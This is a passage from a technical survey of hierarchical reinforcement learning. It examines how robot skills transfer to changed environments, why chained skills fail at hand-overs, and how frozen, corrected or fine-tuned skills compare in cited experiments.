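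Park, Oh and colleagues also changed the background in a four-legged robot's camera images and scored the robot by the number of different places it reached. With plain backgrounds in new colours, it kept 81% of its original score with the restricted input and 41% without it. With colour gradients, it kept 62% and 23%. The restricted input reduced the loss considerably, but the robot still lost more than a third of its score with gradients, although the background has no physical effect on its movement.

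GenDa removes information because $\phi$ contains it, even if the skill needs it, whereas USB+ATR at least checks whether the same action has the same effect. GenDa is simpler because it needs no model of the next state, but it is more likely to discard something useful. Park, Oh and colleagues note that the result depends on the quality of $\phi$, and that rewarding large movements hinders the small, precise ones that manipulation requires.

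#### Recognising the same local problem

Daval, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL*, observe that many parts of an environment work the same way over short distances. For each state, they consider the small MDP of all states the agent can reach within $k$ steps. Two states share local dynamics if their small MDPs match under bisimulation. A wall 30 steps away therefore doesn't affect a 25-step skill.

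Comparing such MDPs directly is impractical, so their method, CARL, looks for repeated action sequences in the recordings. It trains one network $\phi$ on pairs of states and goals and another, $\psi$, on the $k$-step action sequences $\mathbf{a}$ that connect them. For a batch of $B$ recorded segments, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp\big(\langle \phi(s_i,g_i), \psi(\mathbf{a}_i)\rangle / \tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp\big(\langle \phi(s_i,g_i), \psi(\mathbf{a}_j)\rangle / \tau\big)}$$

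Here $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes good matches from bad ones. The loss is low when each pair matches its own action sequence much better than the other sequences in the batch. Pairs that require the same movements end up close together, as they do in the first part of USB+ATR.

Daval and colleagues added CARL to HIQL, an existing method in which a high-level policy sets subgoals for a low-level one. They tested the combination in gridworld rooms that were identical except for their coordinates. When both policies trained in one of five rooms, HIQL with CARL solved the task in the other four, while HIQL alone failed to generalise. In a larger test, the agent trained in four of 20 rooms. HIQL with CARL solved 12 of the other 16, and HIQL alone solved 8.

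Position is the only difference between the rooms, so the test isolates its effect unusually well. But in the five-room test, CARL's encoder had trained on data from all the rooms, including those the policy had not trained in. It had already learned that the rooms were alike, so the result does not show that CARL would recognise a room it had never encountered. Even in the larger test, the agent failed in a quarter of the rooms, although they posed exactly the same problem. This is possibly because the low-level policy in this combination still receives the full state alongside CARL's description of the subgoal, so its actions can still depend on coordinates.

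CARL also improved HIQL on 20 of 22 standard tasks, but the layout does not change in these tasks. It did not help in an ant maze with portals (41% against 42%), where Daval and colleagues suspect that random transitions are the problem. Success can depend heavily on $k$. In the largest ant maze, it was 4% with $k = 5$, 73% with $k = 25$ and 26% with $k = 75$, so "local" has to be redefined for different environments.

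### When the hidden information matters

All these methods assume that the skill doesn't need the information they remove. Vereecken and colleagues give a small example in which it does. From the starting state, action $a$ leads to one state and action $b$ to another. If the agent then takes action $a$, it gets no reward in the state reached by $a$ and a reward of 1 in the state reached by $b$. If an abstraction merges these two states, the agent can't predict the reward for $a$ without remembering its previous action. Its observations then no longer have the Markov property, which the theory of options depends on.

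Exact bisimulation would separate the two states because the same action has different effects in them. A learned version can separate states only if the recordings show such a difference. Suppose the microwave door in the kettle example was sometimes open in training, but the arm never came near it. The door had no effect in the recordings, so the skill learns to ignore it. In another kitchen, the open door stands between the kettle and the stove, and the skill pushes the kettle into the door.

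Position can matter too. Suppose a robot must cross a corridor of 20 cells, five of which are covered in oil that its sensors can't detect. Any slip ends the attempt. Its fast gait succeeds with probability 0.99 on a dry cell and 0.80 on an oily one. Its careful gait succeeds with probability 0.99 on both but takes two steps per cell. The table shows three possible skills in the training building and in a building where the oil covers five other cells.

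| Skill | Steps | Success in training building | Success in new building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers where the oil was | 25 | 82% | 28% |
| Ignores position, always fast | 20 | 28% | 28% |
| Ignores position, always careful | 40 | 82% | 82% |

The first skill relies on position, the only clue to where the oil is in the training building, so it fails to predict the oil in the new one. Without position as an input, the only safe choice is to use the careful gait everywhere. The resulting skill transfers to the new building but takes 60% longer in the training building, a trade-off that makes more sense the more often the layout changes. A sensor that detects oil would avoid this trade-off, because oil calls for the careful gait in both buildings, while the same position may be oily in one and dry in the other.

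Bisimulation doesn't solve this problem. The same step has different effects on oily and dry cells, so $\beta$ should separate them. But if only the coordinates indicate where the oil is, $\beta$ can separate the cells only by retaining the coordinates, and it would then mark the old locations as oily in a new layout. The point maze has the same problem with walls because its state contains only position. A representation that correctly marks the cells next to a wall in the training maze marks the wrong cells when the walls are elsewhere.

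In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning for efficient exploration and transfer*, Steccanella, Totaro and colleagues (2020) divide the state into a part common to all tasks and a part specific to one task. They learn options only on the common part and explicitly assume that task-specific actions never affect it. This assumption holds if the common part is the agent's location and the task is to collect objects. But if one object is a key to a door between two rooms, the assumption fails because whether the agent can walk through the door depends on the task-specific part.

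The high-level policy can compensate for some of the information the skill doesn't receive. In the experiments with USB+ATR, it had access to the full state, so in a kitchen it could detect an open microwave and choose to close it before moving the kettle. This requires a skill that closes the door and training in which open doors caused failures. The policy can also choose a new skill only when the current one ends. With eight-step skills, it can respond to a change almost at once, but if someone opens the microwave in the middle of a 200-step skill, neither level responds until the kettle has hit the door.

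## Running skills in sequence

A skill can also fail because of the skill that ran before it, even though nobody has changed the environment. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that puts a potato in a bowl and then moves the bowl to a cabinet. The robot learned the second skill from recordings in which the bowl was empty. The task is still possible with a potato in the bowl, but the camera image differs from every image in those recordings, so the skill may fail.

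The test described earlier, which runs each option alone, can detect this problem only if its starting states include those in which other options end.

### The gap at the hand-over

Let $d_i$ be the distribution of states from which skill $i$ starts during training, and let $e_{i-1}$ be the distribution of states that the earlier skills produce when they all succeed. *AtomBridge* (2026), a paper on robots that carry out scientific experiments, calls the mismatch between two such distributions the skill-chaining gap.

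Some mismatches are harmless, so it helps to measure the gap by its effect. If $g_i(s)$ is the probability that skill $i$ succeeds from state $s$, the hand-over lowers its success rate by

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_i}[g_i(s)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim e_{i-1}}[g_i(s)]$$

and a chain of $K$ skills succeeds with probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim e_{i-1}}[g_i(s)]$$

where $e_0$ is the distribution of states at the start of the chain. Suppose a robot always manages to open a drawer, and places a bowl on a plate 90% of the time with the drawer closed but only 30% of the time with it open. Separate tests suggest that the chain will succeed 90% of the time. It actually succeeds 30% of the time, so the hand-over costs 60 percentage points. The dynamics and rewards are the same throughout.

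### What a changed scene does to a single skill

BOSS is a benchmark for this problem, built on the robot simulator LIBERO. It has 44 tasks for a robot arm, each requiring one skill, such as opening a drawer. For each task, a program creates variations by moving or adding objects, opening or closing furniture, or putting something in a container. The changes resemble what earlier skills might leave behind, and the task remains possible.

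Yang and colleagues tested four policies that act from camera images. All four learned by imitating recordings, not by reinforcement learning. The table gives their average success over the 44 tasks, in per cent.

| Policy | Original scene | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC-RESNET-RNN | 43 | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| BC-RESNET-T | 83 | 67 | 55 | 49 |
| BC-VIT-T | 84 | 74 | 53 | 56 |
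| OpenVLA | 81 | 54 | 46 | 35 |

For one change, Yang and colleagues report average relative drops in success of 67%, 35%, 34% and 54%. These averages include only the tasks on which success fell (50% to 68% of tasks, depending on the policy), so random variation alone would produce a drop. Calculated from the averages over all tasks, the drops are 42%, 19%, 12% and 33%. With three changes, they are still substantial, at 47%, 41%, 33% and 57%.

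*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports mean relative drops of 45% over one hand-over and 51% over two, and credits these figures to BOSS. Neither figure appears in the BOSS tables. Averaging the results in those tables over the four policies gives 48% for one change and 59% for two, again counting only the tasks that got worse. The two sets of figures are similar, but the exact values of 45% and 51% remain unconfirmed.

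### Three skills in a row

Wagh and colleagues used the BOSS tasks to find out which changes left behind by earlier skills cause later ones to fail. Each of their chains combines three tasks in one continuous episode. In one chain, the robot opens a drawer, puts a bowl on a plate and then puts the bowl in the cabinet. When the robot reaches a skill's goal, the simulator returns the arm to its home position, leaves the drawers and objects where they are, and starts the next skill. Each skill is a separate network trained by imitation.

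The main analysis covers the ten chains, out of 20, that succeeded at most 30% of the time. The 13 skills in these chains succeed 79% of the time on average when each starts from its usual states, with individual rates between 35% and 100%. In sequence, the robot completes the first skill in 88.5% of episodes, the first two in 34.3% and all three in 7.6%. The third skill therefore succeeds in about 22% of the episodes that reach it. If starting a skill where the previous one ended did not lower its success rate, the robot would complete all three skills in roughly 55% of episodes ($0.885 \times 0.79^2$).

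These are severe cases, because Wagh and colleagues selected the chains for their low success. Over all 20 chains, average success was 28.6%.

In an experiment to find the cause, the simulator returned selected parts of the scene to where they had been in a skill's training after that skill stalled. Without any reset, 9.8% of the chains succeeded. Resetting the arm raised this to 13.2%, a difference within the noise. Resetting the arm and drawers gave 21.2%. Resetting the arm and the objects that the stalled skill doesn't handle gave 26.8%, and resetting everything gave 51.8%.

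If the gains from resetting the drawers and resetting the objects added up, resetting both would give about 35%. The actual effect is larger, which makes sense if either an open drawer or a misplaced bottle can stop a skill on its own, because fixing only one leaves the other in the way.

Wagh and colleagues conclude that the robot's posture is not the bottleneck. But the simulator already returns the arm to its home position at every hand-over, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a skill starts with the arm wherever the last skill left it.

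### Detecting a stall and restoring the scene

The recovery method of Wagh and colleagues has three parts. A monitor estimates the current skill's progress from camera images and raises an alarm when the estimate stops rising. A restoration skill then returns the drawer to its original position. They trained this skill by reinforcement learning from about 14,000 recorded failure states, with a reward based on the distance to the correct position. Finally, they fine-tuned the later skills on 581 demonstrations that start from the states where recovery ends.

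| Method | Success over all three skills (%) |
|---|---|
| No recovery | 7.6 |
| Return the arm home and retry | 12.9 |
| Fine-tuned skills only | 11.4 |
| Restoration only | 17.5 |
| Restoration and fine-tuned skills | 26.5 |
| Exact reset by the simulator | 51.8 |

The full method more than triples the success rate, but a simple retry accounts for some of the gain. Restoration alone is less than five points better than retrying, and the large improvement appears only when restoration is combined with fine-tuning. The difference between the full method and no recovery is barely statistically significant (p = 0.047, over ten chains and without correction for multiple comparisons), and neither part is significant by itself. The full method closes about 43% of the gap between no recovery and an exact reset.

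Restoration can raise or lower the success rate. In one chain with an open drawer in the way, it raised success to 27%, from 0% with a plain retry. In two chains where the next skill had to operate the drawer, restoration lowered success from 30% to 21% and from 20% to 10%. Three chains with a loose object in the wrong place never succeeded with either method.

The scoring also favours putting things back as they were. The simulator moves on as soon as the robot reaches a skill's goal, so the robot apparently isn't penalised for closing a drawer that the first skill had to open. An owner who wanted the drawer left open would count that as a failure.

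The evidence from a real robot arm is weak. Restoration rescued 3 of 21 failed attempts, compared with 0 of 19 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The monitor had only an outside camera, and it was not reliably better than chance at detecting failures. Wagh and colleagues point out that a failed grasp is often invisible from outside, and recommend adding sensors to the wrist and gripper.

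### Skill chaining

In these studies, researchers trained the skills separately and joined them afterwards. In skill chaining, which Konidaris and Barto introduced in 2009, the agent learns each skill so that it ends where the next can begin. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal from nearby states, and learns the option's initiation set, the states from which it succeeds. Those states become the subgoal of a second option. The agent continues backwards in this way until an option's initiation set contains the task's start state.

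If $G_i$ is the set of states in which option $i$ ends and $I_{i+1}$ is the initiation set of the next one, the aim is

$$G_i \subseteq I_{i+1}$$

Klissarov and colleagues describe such an option as a funnel that takes the agent from a broad set of states to a narrow one. To run two options in sequence, the narrow set where the first ends has to lie inside the broad set where the second can start.

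*Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining* (Bagaria and Konidaris, 2020) combined skill chaining with deep neural networks. One difficulty is that all the options keep changing while the agent learns. If the last option in the chain fails a few times, the agent may shrink that option's initiation set. The option before it then has to reach a smaller or different region, which its policy hasn't learned to do. It starts to fail as well, its own initiation set shrinks, and the failures spread back along the chain.

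Bagaria, Senthil and colleagues (2021), in *Robustly Learning Composable Options in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose three remedies, one for each part of an option.

#### Two classifiers for the initiation set

When a single classifier is used to predict where an option may start, the set of states it accepts tends to shrink. The agent starts the option only from states the classifier already accepts, so a success hardly changes the boundary, while a failure can move it inwards. The agent also can't discover other states from which the option would work.

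Bagaria and colleagues therefore learn two classifiers for each option. The optimistic classifier determines where the agent may start the option, and it includes states where success is uncertain so that the agent explores them. The pessimistic classifier includes only states from which the option is very likely to succeed, and these states form the subgoal of the preceding option. For an option that opens a door, the optimistic classifier might include a position at an awkward angle to the door, while the pessimistic classifier might include only positions directly in front of it. The preceding option would then bring the agent to one of those positions. As the agent gains experience, the two classifiers should converge on the option's true initiation set.

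Slivinski (2020), in *Robust Deep Skill Chaining*, tested an earlier version in a simple maze. With a single classifier that kept learning, the initiation sets drifted towards the goal until most were gathered around it. With two classifiers and the next option's pessimistic region used as negative examples, they stayed spread out over the maze.

Slivinski also had the agent check for breaks in the chain, where no recorded state belonged to the initiation sets of both neighbouring options. The agent then learned an extra option to join the two options. These changes repaired the chain but did not clearly improve the agent's reward, which varied widely between runs. The classifiers used only the agent's position, so an agent that arrived in the right place but was moving fast in the wrong direction would count as ready for the next option.

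#### Policies that accept a moving subgoal

The second remedy gives the option's policy a target state as an extra input. When the subgoal region moves, the agent picks a new target inside it, so the policy doesn't have to learn a new task from the beginning. The agent trains this policy with hindsight experience replay, which reuses a failed attempt as an example of how to reach the state where it ended.

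The agent can pick a target from which the next option has succeeded before, or calculate which target gives the best route to the final goal. The first rule is simple but can waste steps. In an open arena, a simulated ant robot sometimes ran past the goal to reach a reliable starting state for the next option on the far side. The second rule avoided these detours and earned a higher reward.

#### Planning each action with a learned model

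For the third remedy, the agent learns a model of the dynamics from the experience of all its options. At every step, it uses the model to predict the results of different action sequences of length $H$, and looks for the sequence that maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, g) + \gamma^{H} V(s_H, g)$$

where $R$ is the reward for target $g$ and $V$ estimates what the agent can still earn after the last predicted state. It takes only the first action and then plans again, so errors in the model have less time to accumulate. Bagaria and colleagues chose this approach because model-based learning is often more stable and needs less experience.

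#### Results in ant mazes

To measure the reliability of a chain, Bagaria and colleagues multiply the success rates of its options:

$$p_{\text{chain}} = \prod_i \frac{\text{successful runs of option } i}{\text{all runs of option } i}$$

In a U-shaped ant maze, each remedy raised this probability further when added to the previous ones. The probability stayed low, partly because the measure assumes that the agent runs the options in a fixed order and never retries one that failed.

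Bagaria and colleagues also report that their agent needed at most a fifth of the experience that deep skill chaining did. In the two harder mazes, one large and one with four rooms, deep skill chaining and the flat agents never reached the goal. These results, averaged over five runs, were strong in 2021, and they show that an agent can learn options that fit together in one environment. Because the mazes did not change between training and testing, the results do not show whether the options still fit together after a wall moves or the floor becomes slippery.

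### Choosing a remedy

When skills fail in sequence, a designer can train the next skill from a wider range of starting states, narrow the range of states in which the previous skill ends, insert a recovery skill, or check the state and not run the next skill if the state is unsuitable. If a simulator is available, the reset experiment of Wagh and colleagues is a useful first step because it shows which part of the scene or robot a remedy has to address. According to *LodeStar* (2025), which presents a method for training robot hands, existing remedies typically need a lot of interaction with the environment, annotated demonstrations or heavy computation.

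#### Widening the start states

In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated arm to reach for a cube, grasp it and lift it. After training one skill, they ran it 500 times, saved the complete simulator state at each success, and started the next skill's training from these states.

In the chain, the three skills succeeded 95.6%, 91.2% and 98.5% of the time, each within three points of its success rate when run alone, and the whole chain succeeded 85.8% of the time. The drop from chaining was much smaller than in the BOSS chains, but reaching for a cube leaves the scene almost unchanged. The study also did not test a chain whose skills were trained only from ordinary starting states, so it doesn't show how much the saved states helped.

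A flat policy did better on average, at 91.4%, although one of its 15 training runs failed completely. The chain took about 195,000 training steps, against 292,000 for the flat runs that reached the required success rate. But the chain's figure excludes the 1,000 episodes that produced the saved states. If those episodes averaged 97 steps, the two totals would be about equal.

This remedy requires a simulator or some other way to recreate the end states. The designer also has to repeat the training whenever a skill gets a new predecessor, and the range of starting states grows as more orders of skills become possible.

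More varied data has not been enough for skills learned by imitation. Yang and colleagues replayed the recorded movements in changed scenes, which increased the training data from 2,000 to 57,000 demonstrations. Success in scenes with one change rose from 25% to 31% for the weakest policy and stayed at 54% for OpenVLA, but fell from 67% to 54% and from 74% to 64% for the other two. When Wagh and colleagues fine-tuned on ten times as many hand-over demonstrations, success without restoration rose only from 11.4% to 11.7%.

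A skill trained to start from a wider range of states may still perform badly from the states where the previous skill ends, or it may get worse from its old starting states. The designer has to measure performance from each set of states separately, because an average over both can hide either problem.

#### Narrowing the end states

*SkillWeave* (Tamura, Dong and colleagues, 2026) leaves both skills unchanged and steers the end of the first one. When the first skill is about to finish, the robot samples several short action sequences from that skill's policy and predicts the posture in which each would end. It runs the sequence predicted to end closest to the postures from which the next skill's demonstrations began, then repeats the process until its posture is close enough.

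They tested this with a real robot hand on three tasks, including unscrewing a nut and putting it in a container. The robot completed 16 of 60 attempts (27%) with steering and 3 of 60 without it. With steering, the chains achieved on average 87% of the success expected from the separate skills, compared with 14% without it. The robot's posture at the hand-over can therefore matter a great deal. This effect could not appear in the BOSS chains because the arm returned to its home position each time. Most attempts still failed even with steering, because several of the separate skills were unreliable.

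Steering needs no further training, but it adds computation and movement at each hand-over. It can only choose among endings that the first skill's policy already produces. It also compares only the posture of the arm and hand, so it would not detect an open drawer. If the robot reaches the time limit without getting close to a suitable posture, the first skill probably cannot produce one. If it gets close and the next skill still fails, the cause is more likely the scene or the next skill itself.

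#### Inserting a recovery skill

A recovery skill acts after the first skill has ended, so it can correct changes the first skill cannot avoid making. It requires training another skill, a way to detect when that skill is needed, and a known state to return to. Wagh and colleagues trained their restoration skill separately for each scene. A recovery skill must also leave some changes in place. Yang and colleagues point out that if a robot has put a potato in a bowl, taking it out would make the bowl look familiar again but undo the robot's work.

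The recovery skill's own success rate is a poor guide to its usefulness. A version that Wagh and colleagues trained to put loose objects back succeeded 65% of the time on its own, but chains that used it succeeded only about 10% of the time. The designer should measure how often the next skill succeeds after recovery, and compare that with how often it succeeds after a plain retry that takes the same number of steps. If the retry does better, the recovery skill may be undoing something the next skill needs.

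#### Checking before the skill starts

The agent can also estimate a skill's chance of success from the current state and not start the skill if that chance is too low. *LISPR* (2020), a method for reusing policies as options, uses predictors of success, which are essentially value functions, to learn each option's initiation set, the states where it can start. *Effectively Learning Initiation Sets in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Bagaria, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2023) reports a method that learns better initiation sets faster than earlier methods in a gridworld and the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

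The check takes little time, but the predictor needs examples of failure as well as success, and its estimates become outdated when the skill or the environment changes. Refusing to run a skill also doesn't complete the task. In the worst BOSS chains, a perfect check would prevent most failed attempts at the third skill, but the robot would complete no more chains unless it had another skill to use.

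A wrongly accepted skill is easy to find because it starts and fails, but a wrongly refused skill never runs, so the agent doesn't learn that it would have succeeded. The designer can find wrong refusals by running a sample of the refused skills in simulation, where failure does no damage, and counting how many succeed.

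## Keeping, adapting or replacing skills in a new environment

If a check rules out a skill, or the skill runs but keeps failing, the agent needs another way to complete the task. The designer can choose among five strategies with different requirements: freezing the skills and retraining only the high-level policy, correcting a frozen skill from outside, fine-tuning every level, selecting from a large repertoire, or learning new skills.

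| Strategy | Experience in the changed environment | Access and preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the skills, retrain the high-level policy | Enough to learn which skill works where | The ability to run the skills |
| Correct a frozen skill from outside | Enough to learn the correction | The meaning of the skill's inputs and outputs |
| Fine-tune every level | Enough to retrain skills and high-level policy together | The skills' parameters |
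| Select from a repertoire | A few trials | Many varied skills, prepared in advance |
| Learn new skills | Usually the most | Rewards, demonstrations or successful runs to learn from |

The table is not ordered by the amount of computation required. In the studies below, a damaged robot found a new gait in about a minute, but only because millions of gaits had already been tried in simulation. Learning a correction around a frozen skill took 500 million simulated steps, even though the skill itself stayed unchanged.

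### Keeping the skills frozen

Freezing skills takes little training because only the high-level policy has to learn, and it makes few decisions per task. Earlier test results can also remain valid. An engineer who has measured how often a grasping skill drops a cup can still use that figure if the change doesn't affect grasping. If the cups become more slippery, the same parameters produce a different result and the engineer has to measure again. Frozen skills can transfer well when only the layout changes, as USB+ATR's skills did in unseen mazes.

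The main objection to freezing skills is that a high-level policy can't produce a behaviour that none of them contains. Li, Florensa and colleagues (2019) tested this limit in *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, using a task where a simulated robot collects apples and avoids bombs. The robot's six skills had been trained to travel as far as possible, but the new task penalised speed, and no choice among six fast gaits could make the robot walk slowly. At first, the agent learned as quickly with frozen skills as with HiPPO, their method for fine-tuning both the skills and the high-level policy, but HiPPO reached a higher final return. An agent with little training time might therefore have lost nothing by keeping its skills frozen.

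Letting the high-level policy choose primitive actions as well as skills removes the limit in principle, as it did in the four-room gridworld. On a robot with many joints, however, the policy would have to learn the missing behaviour one small movement at a time, which is the work skills are meant to avoid.

### Correcting a skill from outside

Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026), in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, leave a skill frozen but edit the numbers that enter and leave it. Their skill moves a single cube to a goal position, and the new task is to arrange many cubes. One network selects the next cube, and the skill receives a description of the scene in which that cube is the only one. A second network, the warping policy, looks at the surrounding cubes and applies a multiplier $m$ and an offset $o$ to every input and output $x$ of the skill:

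$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + o$$

With $m = 1$ and $o = 0$, the number passes through unchanged. With $m = 0$, the warping policy replaces it with $o$. For example, if a stack is in the way, the warping policy can shift the goal the skill receives so that the robot takes a detour. The skill has 47 inputs and 8 outputs, and the warping policy chooses an $m$ and an $o$ for each, or 110 numbers at every step.

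The researchers trained the method, which they call WAVE, in simulation on scenes with at most nine cubes and compared it with other ways to reuse the same skill. The table shows the success rate, in per cent, for building stacks three cubes high after training with one to seven cubes.

| Method | 1 cube | 2 cubes | 3 cubes | 6 cubes | 30 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAVE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 48 |
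| Frozen skill, simple rule for picking cubes | 97 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Frozen skill, learned subgoals | 83 | 53 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned skill, kept close to the original | 98 | 64 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| WAVE with input edits fixed for each episode | 100 | 98 | 100 | 90 | 0 |

The row for learned subgoals shows the limit of frozen skills. The frozen skill here grasps a cube and holds it but never lets go by itself. A subgoal can bring the cube above the stack but can't make the gripper release it properly. (The skill still succeeds with one cube because an episode counts as a success even if the last cube is still in the gripper.) WAVE adds the release by overriding the skill's output.

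The comparison with fine-tuning is less conclusive. Nine of the ten alternatives that Mattes and colleagues tested failed on cube counts within their training range. These nine did not learn the task with this amount of training, and the experiment can't show how they would have performed with more.

Input edits mattered more than output edits in the stacking task. Averaged over cube counts beyond the training range, WAVE succeeded 82% of the time, a version that edited only inputs 81%, and a version that edited only outputs 22%. An output edit can stop the robot from hitting an obstacle, but the skill has no information about the obstacle and keeps steering towards it. Both kinds of edit were necessary for pyramids, where each cube rests on others and the release has to be gentle. There, WAVE succeeded 47% of the time, the input-only version 7%, and the output-only version 15%.

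These results come from a gantry, a robot that hangs from overhead rails. A robot arm with a gripper scored only 75% with six cubes and 37% with ten, probably because its larger body knocks over neighbouring cubes. A physical arm placed all five cubes in a two-tower task in 8 of 10 runs.

#### When the correction is guaranteed to work

Mattes and colleagues also prove when a corrected skill keeps its original success rate. Let $P(s,a)$ give the next state in the environment where the skill was trained and $P'(s,a)$ the next state in the changed one. $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the edits of the skill's inputs and outputs. The condition is

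$$W_{\text{in}}\,P'(s,\, W_{\text{out}}\,a) = P(W_{\text{in}}\,s,\, a)$$

The left side is the input the skill receives after a corrected step in the changed environment, and the right side is the input it would have received in training. If the two always match, the skill acts as it did in training and succeeds just as often. The proof assumes that the skill is deterministic and has no memory, and that no other object touches the selected cube or the gripper during the attempt.

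If a motor now moves half as far for each command, doubling the output satisfies the condition, as long as the motor accepts the larger command. But if the floor makes the robot slip at random, no multiplier or offset can cancel the slip in advance. A correction also fails if two cubes look identical but differ in friction, because they need different edits and the warping policy can't tell them apart.

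The guarantee covers edits that stay the same throughout an attempt and do not override the skill's output. WAVE may change its edits at every step and has to override the output to release a cube, so its success in the experiments does not follow from the proof.

A separate theorem limits the number of attempts needed to place $N$ cubes. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the next attempt places its cube with probability at least $p$ and places no other. It knocks at most $\lambda$ placed cubes out of position on average, and never more than $\lambda_{\max}$. If the net progress $\rho = p - \lambda$ is positive, the expected number of attempts is at most $N/\rho$. For any $c > 1/\rho$ such that $cN$ is a whole number,

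$$\Pr(\text{unfinished after } cN \text{ attempts}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{2(\rho c - 1)^2 N}{c\,(1+\lambda_{\max})^2}\right)$$

In the stacking task, $p$ was 0.81 with three cubes and 0.76 with thirty, so placing a cube became only slightly harder. But the number of cubes knocked out of position per attempt rose from 0.17 to 0.64, and net progress fell from 0.64 to 0.11. The theorem's upper bound on expected attempts per cube therefore rises from about 1.6 to 9, while the time limit allowed about eight attempts per cube. For pyramids of twenty cubes, net progress was slightly negative, so the theorem gives no bound.

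These figures are averages over episodes, so they don't confirm the theorem's assumptions, which must hold after every possible history. The probability limit is also loose. With seven cubes and eight attempts per cube, it allows a 50% failure rate, but only 2% of episodes failed. The theorem doesn't depend on how the skill is corrected. Its practical use is to suggest measuring how much earlier work each new attempt destroys in any long task.

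### Fine-tuning every level

HiPPO trains the high-level policy and the skills together. Every $p$ steps, the high-level policy $\pi_h(z \mid s)$ picks a code $z$, and the skill policy $\pi_l(a \mid s,z)$ chooses the actions. Joint training is difficult because several skills could have produced the same actions. The probability of a run $\tau$ therefore includes, for each stretch of $p$ steps, a sum over all the skills the agent might have chosen. The logarithm of this sum doesn't separate into one part for each level.

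Li and colleagues keep only the term for the skill that the agent actually chose in stretch $k$:

$$\nabla \log P(\tau) \approx \sum_k \nabla \log \pi_h(z_k \mid s_{kp}) + \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_l(a_t \mid s_t, z_k)$$

The first sum trains the high-level policy as if the skills were its actions, and the second trains the skill policy as if the code were part of the state. HiPPO weights each term by how much better the outcome was than expected. It also applies PPO's safeguard against large updates, so the agent gains nothing by changing the probability of a choice by more than 10% in one round.

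The approximation works if the skills are distinct. If every skill other than the chosen one gives each recorded action a probability below $\epsilon$, the error is of order $nH\epsilon^{p-1}$ for $n$ skills and $H$ steps. The proof needs this limit to hold for every action, but Li and colleagues measured an average probability, which was about 0.1. If 0.1 were the limit, the error would be negligible for skills of ten steps. The cosine similarity between the approximate and exact gradients, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.94 and 0.98, so the approximation is good but not as close as the formula suggests.

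#### Random durations

HiPPO also draws the duration of each skill at random, between 5 and 15 steps, instead of always using 10. The skills then end in more varied states, which gives the next skill a wider range of starting states to train from. Li and colleagues expected this to make the skills more robust, and tested whether it did by changing a robot's mass, joint damping, inertia or friction without further training. The table averages the returns over these four changes.

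| | Snake robot, original | Snake robot, changed | Ant robot, original | Ant robot, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat PPO | 2.72 | 2.69 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| HiPPO, ten steps | 4.38 | 3.21 | 3.84 | 3.16 |
| HiPPO, random duration | 5.11 | 3.84 | 3.22 | 3.04 |

HiPPO lost a smaller share of its return with random durations than with fixed ones in six of the eight tests. With random durations, it also earned more than the flat policy in all eight. But the flat policy lost a smaller share of its return in seven, so the results don't show that skills are more robust than flat policies. For the ant, fixed durations still gave a higher average return than random ones after the changes.

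The published returns for the snake after the damping and friction changes are identical to two decimals for all three methods, which is very unlikely by chance and may be a copying error. The tests are of historical interest as an early attempt to measure how skill duration affects transfer, but they are weak evidence that random durations help.

They also provide no evidence about fine-tuning, because the agent learned nothing after the changes. Fine-tuning led to better learning than keeping the skills frozen or starting from scratch in both the task with the speed penalty and a second task, in which robots learned six skills on open ground and then had to jump over walls.

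Fine-tuning can also damage a skill. In the cube experiments, the original skill placed a single cube in a stacking task 97% of the time, but this fell to 88% after fine-tuning on scenes with several cubes. Another version that also received information about the neighbouring cubes could no longer place even one cube unless a penalty kept its actions close to those of the original skill.

### Building options from repeated behaviour

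If the existing skills lack a behaviour, the agent can create new ones from its successful runs. Fracture Cluster Options (FraCOs), the clustering method of Cannon and Şimşek, has to decide which recurring fragments are worth keeping, since every additional option makes the high-level policy's choice harder. It scores each cluster of similar fragments by its expected usefulness in future tasks:

$$U = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{n + 1}{N + 2} + f - \sum_{\tau} q_\tau \log_M q_\tau\right)$$

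Here $N$ is the number of tasks so far, and $n$ is the number of those tasks whose successful run contains the cluster. The first term estimates the chance that the cluster appears in a new task. The second term, $f$, is the cluster's share of all fragments. In the third term, $q_\tau$ is the cluster's share of the fragments in run $\tau$, and $M$ is a normalising factor based on the number of clusters. The third term is high when the cluster appears in many runs without dominating any of them.

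Suppose there are 100 clusters and ten runs with 50 fragments each. One cluster appears five times in each of eight runs, and another appears 40 times in a single run. Each accounts for 8% of all fragments. If $M$ is 100, the first cluster scores 0.41 and the second 0.10, so FraCOs gives priority to the behaviour that several tasks share.

In this form, the third term is a sum over runs, so it grows with the number of runs, while the other two can't exceed 1. With 100 runs of the same kind, the third term for the first cluster would rise from 0.4 to 4 and largely determine the score. More importantly, the formula uses only past tasks, so if a new environment requires a movement that was rarely useful before, FraCOs will have discarded it.

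A selected cluster becomes an option that can start in any state that one of its action sequences is likely enough to fit. The option then executes the best-fitting sequence. The agent can repeat the process with these options added to its actions, which produces options made of other options. In small gridworlds, agents with more levels of options learned unseen tasks faster, including tasks in mazes larger than the ones where they found the options.

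#### Tests on Procgen

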